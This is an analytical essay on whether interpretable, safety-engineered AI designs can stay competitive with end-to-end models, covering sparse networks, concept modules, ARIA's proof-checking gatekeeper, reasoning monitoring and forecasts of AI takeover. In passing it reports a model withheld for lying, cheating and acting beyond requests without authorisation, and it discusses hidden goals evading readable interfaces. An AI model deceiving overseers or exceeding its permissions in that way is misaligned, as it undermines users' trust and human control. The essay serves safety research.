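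Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of equal capability, both to train and to run. Some of the gap comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, and scattered weights make poor use of the faster ones. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse networks can never match dense ones in efficiency, because a chip needs extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

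If computation grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each unit six times as effective, as in the earlier example, effective computation grows 24-fold a year. The handicap would then put a sparse model about 1.4 to 2.2 years behind an ordinary one trained on the same budget. A developer with a two-year lead might accept that delay, but its customers would also have to pay far more for every answer. The estimate assumes that the ratio found in small models holds for large ones, which nobody has tested.

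Increasing scale has had mixed effects. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and readability. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that this limit and the high cost of training remain. Researchers have made more progress in reading the networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

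Limiting how many neurons are active at once seems to reduce performance much less than limiting how many connections exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, and only the eight most active could pass anything on. To test how easily the neurons could be interpreted, they had a language model describe what a neuron responds to, then use the description to predict when that neuron would be active. These predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

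The readable model's blocks were eight times wider than the ordinary model's, which is far less than a hundredfold handicap. But the network still has to compute all 8,192 activities to find the top eight, so keeping only eight saves less computation than it might seem to. Korznikov and colleagues think large language models may not have to sacrifice performance for this kind of sparsity, but their evidence comes from one very small model size and very easy text.

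### Predicting through named concepts

Another design, the concept bottleneck, leaves a model's connections dense but gives people names for what the model represents. The model first scores an input on a list of concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the usual drawback is that the list may leave out information the task needs.

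For simple classification, a concept bottleneck can lose very little accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the best version built on GPT-2 averaged 94.9% accuracy over four datasets, compared with 95.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the larger Gemma 2 model, the bottleneck version was slightly ahead. But sorting texts into a few categories needs much less information than writing them.

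The company Guide Labs has tried the idea on a general language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. They placed a concept module between the transformer and its output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

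score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The model learns the unnamed concepts itself, and the residual holds whatever the concepts don't capture. If a model produces an unwanted word, an engineer can see which concepts raised the word's score and turn one of them down.

The module leaves much of the model uninterpreted. After the final stage of training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 89% of the scores. Each score can draw on up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. The researchers kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much. The module sits at the end of the network, so it can show that a concept about publishing raised a word's score, but not why the transformer activated that concept. A hidden goal could affect the output through unnamed concepts, the residual, or an ordinary-looking combination of named concepts.

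Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. In their fits, error fell slightly faster with added computation when models had the module. They attribute this mainly to the smallest models starting at a disadvantage, since the fixed library made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

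For ordinary next-word models, the fits also give a lower error floor with the module, 1.19 against 1.86. But the range for the 1.19 figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59, so I wouldn't treat the lower floor as evidence that concepts improve a model in the long run. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that the penalty didn't visibly grow.

Comparisons with other models are less favourable. The averages below come from Guide Labs, and the two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

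| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of these five rivals as a base model and about 12 points below after instruction training. The base rivals used 2 to 16 times more training computation, and none of them is close to the best models of 2026.

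These gaps don't measure how much the concepts lower scores. The researchers attribute some of the weak scores to a training schedule that hid too many words and to too little mathematics and code in the data. An otherwise identical model trained without the module would give a much better estimate at this size.

The built-in controls also have not, so far, given better control than asking for a concept in the prompt. Before the researchers trained the model to respond to the controls, turning up a concept scored 1.02 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, while prompting scored 1.16. After that training, the controls scored 1.15. They may still be useful when a prompt fails.

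### The gatekeeper that was never built

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million behind a version of the gate that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for checking AI outputs. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. One strand would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, an £18 million strand would develop the machine learning needed to use those tools, and a third would test the resulting "gatekeeper" on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

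In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities "by default". The agency decided that broadening the toolkit's scope and power would be "more catalytic", and moved the £18 million to that work.

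This is an example of the bitter lesson within a safety programme, since general models made a specialised effort look redundant before it had properly begun. But ARIA dropped the learned part and kept the hand-designed languages and proof checkers. It gave these more money because better general models would make them more useful. Lean's role in mathematics has grown for the same reason.

ARIA later dropped its planned second round of trials in physical industries too. The trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that rapid progress falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

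The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. An earlier American programme, which Ammann cites, is a good precedent because its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA plans similar attacks on the systems that teams produce under its current funding call. ARIA's programme is due to end in 2027.

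Dalrymple has since stepped down as director, though he remains a technical adviser. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said he still thinks the basic method is technically feasible where people can reliably audit the specification that the software must meet. In this method, an untrusted AI works inside a secure container and produces software with a proof that it meets the specification. People then check the proof and take only the software out of the container.

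He thinks the failed premise was that every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use such a method. He believes a general slowdown has become unworkable because China is trying to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment, which gives each side reason to expect that it can keep racing. He now wants the tools to help well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another and defend against rogue ones.

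The safest version would accept only problems with a single correct answer, so that an AI could not hide anything harmful in its choice of answer. Dalrymple guesses that such tasks generate 5% to 12% of GDP. That is a very large market, but a developer restricted to it would give up most of what customers want from AI.

I don't think the change of plan was a technical defeat, since ARIA never built the gatekeeper and nobody could test it. Cancelling the machine-learning strand was a change of strategy, and abandoning the gatekeeper as a worldwide standard was a failure of coordination. The technology was also late. In 2022 Dalrymple expected the work to take five to ten years, and he now says it would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of dangerous systems. The first useful world-modelling tools are due at the end of 2027. This fits Soares's prediction that engineered designs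 would arrive too late rather than prove too weak. A delay of several years is a drawback of designing for safety, even if the finished system loses no capability.

### Conjecture's bounded systems

Connor Leahy, who heads the London company Conjecture, told Dalrymple that his plan would take 30 to 60 years. Leahy had an engineered design of his own, "cognitive emulation", which he and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour proposed in 2023. They wanted AI systems that have known limits and reason in steps people can follow. Language models would be components inside a structure that engineers understand.

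By the end of 2024, Conjecture was calling its programme "cognitive software" and presenting it as a new kind of software engineering, in which people write down how to do a task and language models carry out the steps. This is much closer to a workflow than to a new kind of mind. The company's proposals included no comparison with an end-to-end system at equal cost, and there is little public evidence of how far the work has progressed since. The programme therefore doesn't show whether such designs can compete.

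### Keeping the reasoning in words

The most widely used readable design is the reasoning model, which developers did not originally choose for safety. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next. The leading models of 2026 still do this, as far as their developers have described them. But Claude Mythos 5.2's progress at solving problems without written steps suggests that the best models depend on the text less than they used to.

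Hidden-state reasoning would replace some of the words with the network's internal numbers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits.

An internal state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a single word. Most of that capacity may be useless, but the model would no longer have to commit to one word at each step. It could keep track of several possible continuations at once, as a tree search does.

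In 2024 Hao and colleagues at Meta tested this with Coconut, a version of GPT-2 that feeds its internal state back in as the next input. On logic puzzles that required planning, it was right 97% of the time, against 78% for a model that reasoned in words. On school mathematics problems it scored 34%, against 43% for the model that reasoned in words, though it used about a third as many steps. Hidden reasoning is also slower to train, because the computer has to finish each internal step before it can start the next, whereas it can process all the steps in a written example at once.

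It is therefore unclear whether developers have given up any performance to keep reasoning in text. Researchers from several leading laboratories urged them in 2025 to preserve it, but developers may also keep it because it is convenient, since models can learn it from human writing. No leading developer appears to have published a matched comparison showing that it rejected a better hidden-state model. OpenAI researchers found in late 2025 that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation per answer. A developer could accept the extra computation to make its models easier to monitor, but the finding does not show that any developer does so.

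The 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 between models that keep only notes and models that keep their private reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because the private reasoning may be text that outsiders can't see.

### The costs compared

The designs are hard to rank by the extra compute they need because they make different things readable. A weight-sparse network makes the computation itself readable and takes by far the most compute to run. A concept module or a written chain of reasoning takes much less, but the network that produces it remains as hard to read as before.

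| Design | Measured cost | Scale tested | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 times more computation | tens of millions of nonzero weights | research; still very expensive |
| Transformers with few active neurons | blocks eight times wider | five layers, children's stories | research |
| Steerling-8B's concept module | small, fixed penalty in scaling tests; no twin at full size | 8 billion parameters | trained; behind most rivals on benchmarks |
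| ARIA's gatekeeper | none measured; Dalrymple guesses that the strictest version suits 5–12% of GDP | never built | dropped as a general standard; toolkit continues |
| Cognitive software | none published | no public comparison | progress unclear |
| Reasoning in text | unknown for leading models; mixed results for GPT-2 | leading commercial models | in general use |

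## Whether the historical record transfers to safety-motivated designs

Nobody can yet measure how a mature engineered design would compare with its rivals, so critics argue from a reference class of past cases they consider similar. They reason that AI systems with human ideas built in have usually lost, so engineered designs, which also have human ideas built in, will probably lose too. How far to trust this inference depends on who picked the cases, how many of them are independent, whether safety designs share the trait that made the old systems lose, and whether a loss still matters if it comes late enough.

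### Which cases people count

Sutton chose fields in which built-in knowledge famously lost. Clear examples suit a short essay, but they can't show how often built-in knowledge loses. If researchers had tried it in fifty fields and it had lost in only fifteen, an essayist could find four losses as easily as if it had lost in forty-five. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to list the fields before looking up the results, and nobody seems to have done this for AI.

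People also tend to stop calling structure hand-engineered once it has succeeded. When LeCun trained his digit reader in 1989, using the same filter everywhere in an image was a designer's idea about how vision works. Thirty years later, Sutton mentioned convolution in a passage about vision researchers abandoning built-in knowledge. People now count tree search as a general method, though it is also a human idea. If people reclassify every successful idea as a general method, built-in structure fails by definition.

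Defenders of the lesson can reply that their distinction is real. Convolution works for ears, tumours and handwriting because it leaves nearly everything about them to learning, while a rule for finding a dog's eyes works only for dogs. This reply is reasonable if they classify each idea by how much it leaves to learning, not by whether it succeeded. By that standard, engineered designs fall into different groups. Requiring the planner to take its goal from a readable component builds in no knowledge of coins or hospitals, so it resembles convolution, while a fixed library of 33,000 named concepts is closer to the rule about dogs.

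### Brooks and the total cost

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, accused him of overlooking that the human work had moved elsewhere. People designed convolution, they choose the architecture and training method for each problem, and they put what they want the system to know into the labels on its training data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to describe the result as AI succeeding without human knowledge.

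Brooks's best example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which one network for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour a camera records depends heavily on the light, and the network had not learned to correct for this even after training on tens of millions of images. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for the light, or they could collect and label far more images. Brooks regards both as ways of building in knowledge.

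He also objected to the electricity and computing power required. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He added that progress in chips was slowing. He wanted researchers to compare the "total cost" of each solution, including human ingenuity and electricity.

Some of his predictions have held up poorly. He expected that making a network learn what convolution provides would multiply the computation "by many orders of magnitude". Vision transformers learned much of it and, with enough images, needed less computation than the ResNets they were compared with. Progress in individual chips slowed, but developers bought many more of them. His point about where developers' work goes has held up well. For example, TerraZero's developers left traffic cones out of the planner's code and put them on its training roads.

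The best answer to Brooks is that some kinds of human work are much easier to reuse than others. If a general architecture takes 100 years of human labour to develop and a hand-built solution takes 5 years for each task, the hand-built solutions take half as much labour for 10 tasks but two and a half times as much for 50. Engineered designs are therefore more likely to be feasible if their parts also work across many tasks, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect of their specifications and proof tools.

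One commenter on Brooks's reply thought both Sutton and Brooks were right, and that the hard part is finding knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". Lean's kernel comes close to this, since it rules out only invalid proofs, but a fixed list of objects for a planner can also rule out the right action.

### Welling and the supply of data

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with the essay *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He thought Sutton had said too little about data. A flexible network can learn what it needs from plentiful data, but researchers have to supply human knowledge when data are scarce. He also argued that models of how the world produces its data generalize better to unfamiliar conditions. Welling had a professional interest in the answer because he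 worked on networks with built-in symmetries, which he discussed in the TWIML AI interview *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*.

For example, suppose two models learn to predict throws of two dice. A flexible model could learn the frequency of each of the 36 possible results separately, while a structured model would assume that the dice don't affect each other and learn six frequencies for each die. After millions of throws, both predict well. If someone then swaps one die for a loaded one, the structured model has to relearn only six frequencies, while the flexible model has to relearn all 36. A developer who had compared the models only on ordinary throws would have seen no reason to use the structured one.

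Defenders reply that developers can often produce the missing data in simulation, as TerraZero's did for unusual traffic scenes. But inner misalignment is most worrying in situations that nobody thought to simulate. Welling's argument therefore gives engineered designs some of their best support, if their built-in assumptions stay true in those situations. Forecasts of record-breaking weather suggest that the equations for air flow stay true in unfamiliar conditions, but nobody has an equally reliable equation for what people value.

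### Five cases or one

Even a fairly chosen list of defeats may contain less evidence than its length suggests. Start with even odds that engineered designs will lose, and suppose that each past case is three times as likely if that prediction is true as if it is false. For independent cases, the odds multiply:

final odds = starting odds × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1.

That is a probability of 243 ÷ 244, or 99.6%. But if all five cases had the same cause, the last four add no evidence to the first. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

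The table also gives results for cases that count for less, perhaps because someone chose them for their outcome. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Separate causes behind the five cases | Each counts three to one | Each counts 1.5 to one |
|---|---|---|
| five | 99.6% | 88% |
| three | 96% | 77% |
| two | 90% | 69% |
| one | 75% | 60% |

The successes in the historical record have perhaps two or three separate causes, fewer than the number of fields involved, though cheaper computation contributed to all of them. Neural networks transformed vision, speech recognition, translation and Go within about seven years, thanks to similar methods and chips, and Google was involved in most of these changes. Deep Blue's search and the statistical speech recognisers of the 1970s came from earlier decades and used different methods.

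A shared cause can also help the critics' argument. If the earlier systems were all displaced because computation got cheaper, and it is still getting cheaper, then critics can cite that cause and don't need five independent cases. They still need to show that it will affect the new designs in the same way. In most of the earlier cases, developers also had plenty of data and judged systems by average accuracy or games won, whereas safety designs have a different purpose.

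### Structure with a different purpose

Researchers gave speech recognisers phonetic rules to reduce errors, so they had no reason to keep the rules once a system without them made fewer errors. A readable interface is meant to let people find a wrong goal or limit the worst thing a system might do, and an alternative with a better average score may not help with either. For example, superhuman Go programs won almost every ordinary game but still lost to opponents who searched for their weaknesses.

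The record of hand-engineered systems losing to end-to-end learning doesn't show whether structure added for safety achieves its purpose, because almost none of the systems in that record had to reveal a hidden goal.

Structure added for safety can still reduce performance. If an interface discards information that a planner needs, the planner does worse. This loss might be larger than the historical record suggests. Sutton observed that built-in knowledge at least helps in the short term, and researchers kept the rules that improved their results. Safety researchers choose structure because people can read it, so it may reduce performance from the start, as removing most of a network's connections does.

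Whether the cost is worth paying depends partly on who pays for accidents. In this invented example, an accident does $1 million of damage:

| System | Earnings per task | Accidents | Average profit if the developer pays for all damage | Average profit if it pays a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | $100 | 1 in 5,000 tasks | −$100 | $80 |
| Engineered | $80 | 1 in 100,000 tasks | $70 | $79 |

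The engineered system is much better for society in both cases, but a developer that pays for only a tenth of the damage earns slightly more from the more dangerous system. If an accident could destroy the company or kill millions of people, no developer could pay for all the damage. Competition would then favour the more dangerous system unless customers, governments or the developers themselves intervened.

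### Developers sometimes turn down a better model

The critics' argument assumes that developers choose AI systems for their capability. But in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that people expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond people's requests without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

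The model's strengths and faults were connected. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. A design that controlled the model's permissions separately from its persistence might have let the company keep the improvement.

OpenAI's decision is a clear exception to the rule that the most capable system wins, but it did little to promote engineered designs. The company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra within two months. Developers can use any method that passes the safety tests at release, and so far they have mostly used further training and monitoring.

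There is also some evidence of how much developers will sacrifice for safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security, and that it said it had "incurred great cost". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which the company says it won't pass on to customers. If effective computation grows 24-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a 20% handicap sets a developer back about three weeks, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 years for weight-sparse networks. OpenAI's willingness to accept the smaller delay is little evidence of whether anyone would accept the larger one.

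Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models similarly ranks human control above capability, and would have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). But it is still a draft, and it concerns how models behave, so Microsoft could try to meet it with an ordinary trained network.

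### Engines over the ocean

Rules can keep a safer design in use for decades after a cheaper one becomes available. In 1953, American regulators barred twin-engine airliners from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, because if one engine failed, the remaining engine might also fail before the aircraft reached land. Airlines had to fly many ocean routes with three- or four-engine aircraft, which cost more to fuel and maintain. Large twin-engine jets entered service in the 1970s, but American airlines couldn't use them freely on those routes. In 1985, after engines had become much more reliable, regulators began approving twins to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. Twins then took over most long routes, and Boeing delivered its last four-engine 747 in 2023.

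Airlines didn't need to prefer the extra engines, since the same rule applied to their competitors. Regulators could also count engine failures per thousand hours of flight, so they could judge when it was safe to relax the rule. They can do something similar for cars, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Hidden goals are much harder to count. A regulator that required readable AI would have to define "readable", and developers might meet the definition without making the system easier to understand.

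Governments have started to intervene in model releases. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. The request covered who could use one model and set no rule for how developers build models.

### Competition between companies and states

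Voluntary restraint gets less reliable as more developers become able to build dangerous systems. If ten could do so, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If each developer had a 99% chance of holding back and they all decided independently, there would be a 90% chance that all of them held back. But developers watch one another, so their decisions are not fully independent. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's choice can therefore undo another's. A shared rule could make this dependence safer, since each developer would hold back on condition that the others did.

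The leading AI companies don't yet agree on when to slow down. In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that pausing its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In a September interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies needed to put egos and competition aside, and he hinted at a joint plan (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

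Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that cautious companies will otherwise fall behind, and says that another pause, in September, came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

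Company agreements can't remove the pressure that comes from states. The proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The rule about engines worked partly because airlines need permission to land, but a developer can train and use a model within one country, so a rival government could let the developer continue. Doubts about international agreement also contributed to ARIA's retreat from its gatekeeper.

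### How long a lead would have to last

An engineered design that eventually loses to end-to-end learning may still serve its safety purpose if it stays competitive through the years when a misaligned system could first take control. During that time, the design could help people study and align its successors, and a better system could then safely replace it.

Those years may be close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the member who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

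Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

Their dates have moved a lot in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

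Other forecasters disagree about the timing too. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and many others remain sceptical.

Past leads by hand-engineered systems would often have been long enough. Hybrid speech recognisers led for about seven years at Google, and rule-based planners led on nuPlan for about two. If progress is now 1.7 times as fast, a two-year lead would shrink to about 14 months. A lead of that length starting in December 2026 would just last until the end of 2027, but not until mid-2029. OpenAI's workflow for programming contests, which a better model made unnecessary within months, would not have lasted even until the end of 2027.

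However, those systems started out ahead, while most engineered designs for general AI are behind or unfinished. Faster research could help these designs catch up if developers used AI to work on them. A project that needed three more years at the old pace would take about 21 months at 1.7 times that pace, which is still too late for the end of 2027. If the shorter forecasts are right, developers therefore have more reason to use structure they can add to existing models now, such as monitors and independent checks. Designs built from scratch need more time, but a longer wait also gives general methods more time to improve.

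A deliberate slowdown could ease this conflict by holding back the most capable systems while work on safer ones continued. The slowdown would be hard to maintain if the most dangerous methods leaked. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. A developer that planned to use a two-year lead to build a safer design could then lose that lead before the design was ready.
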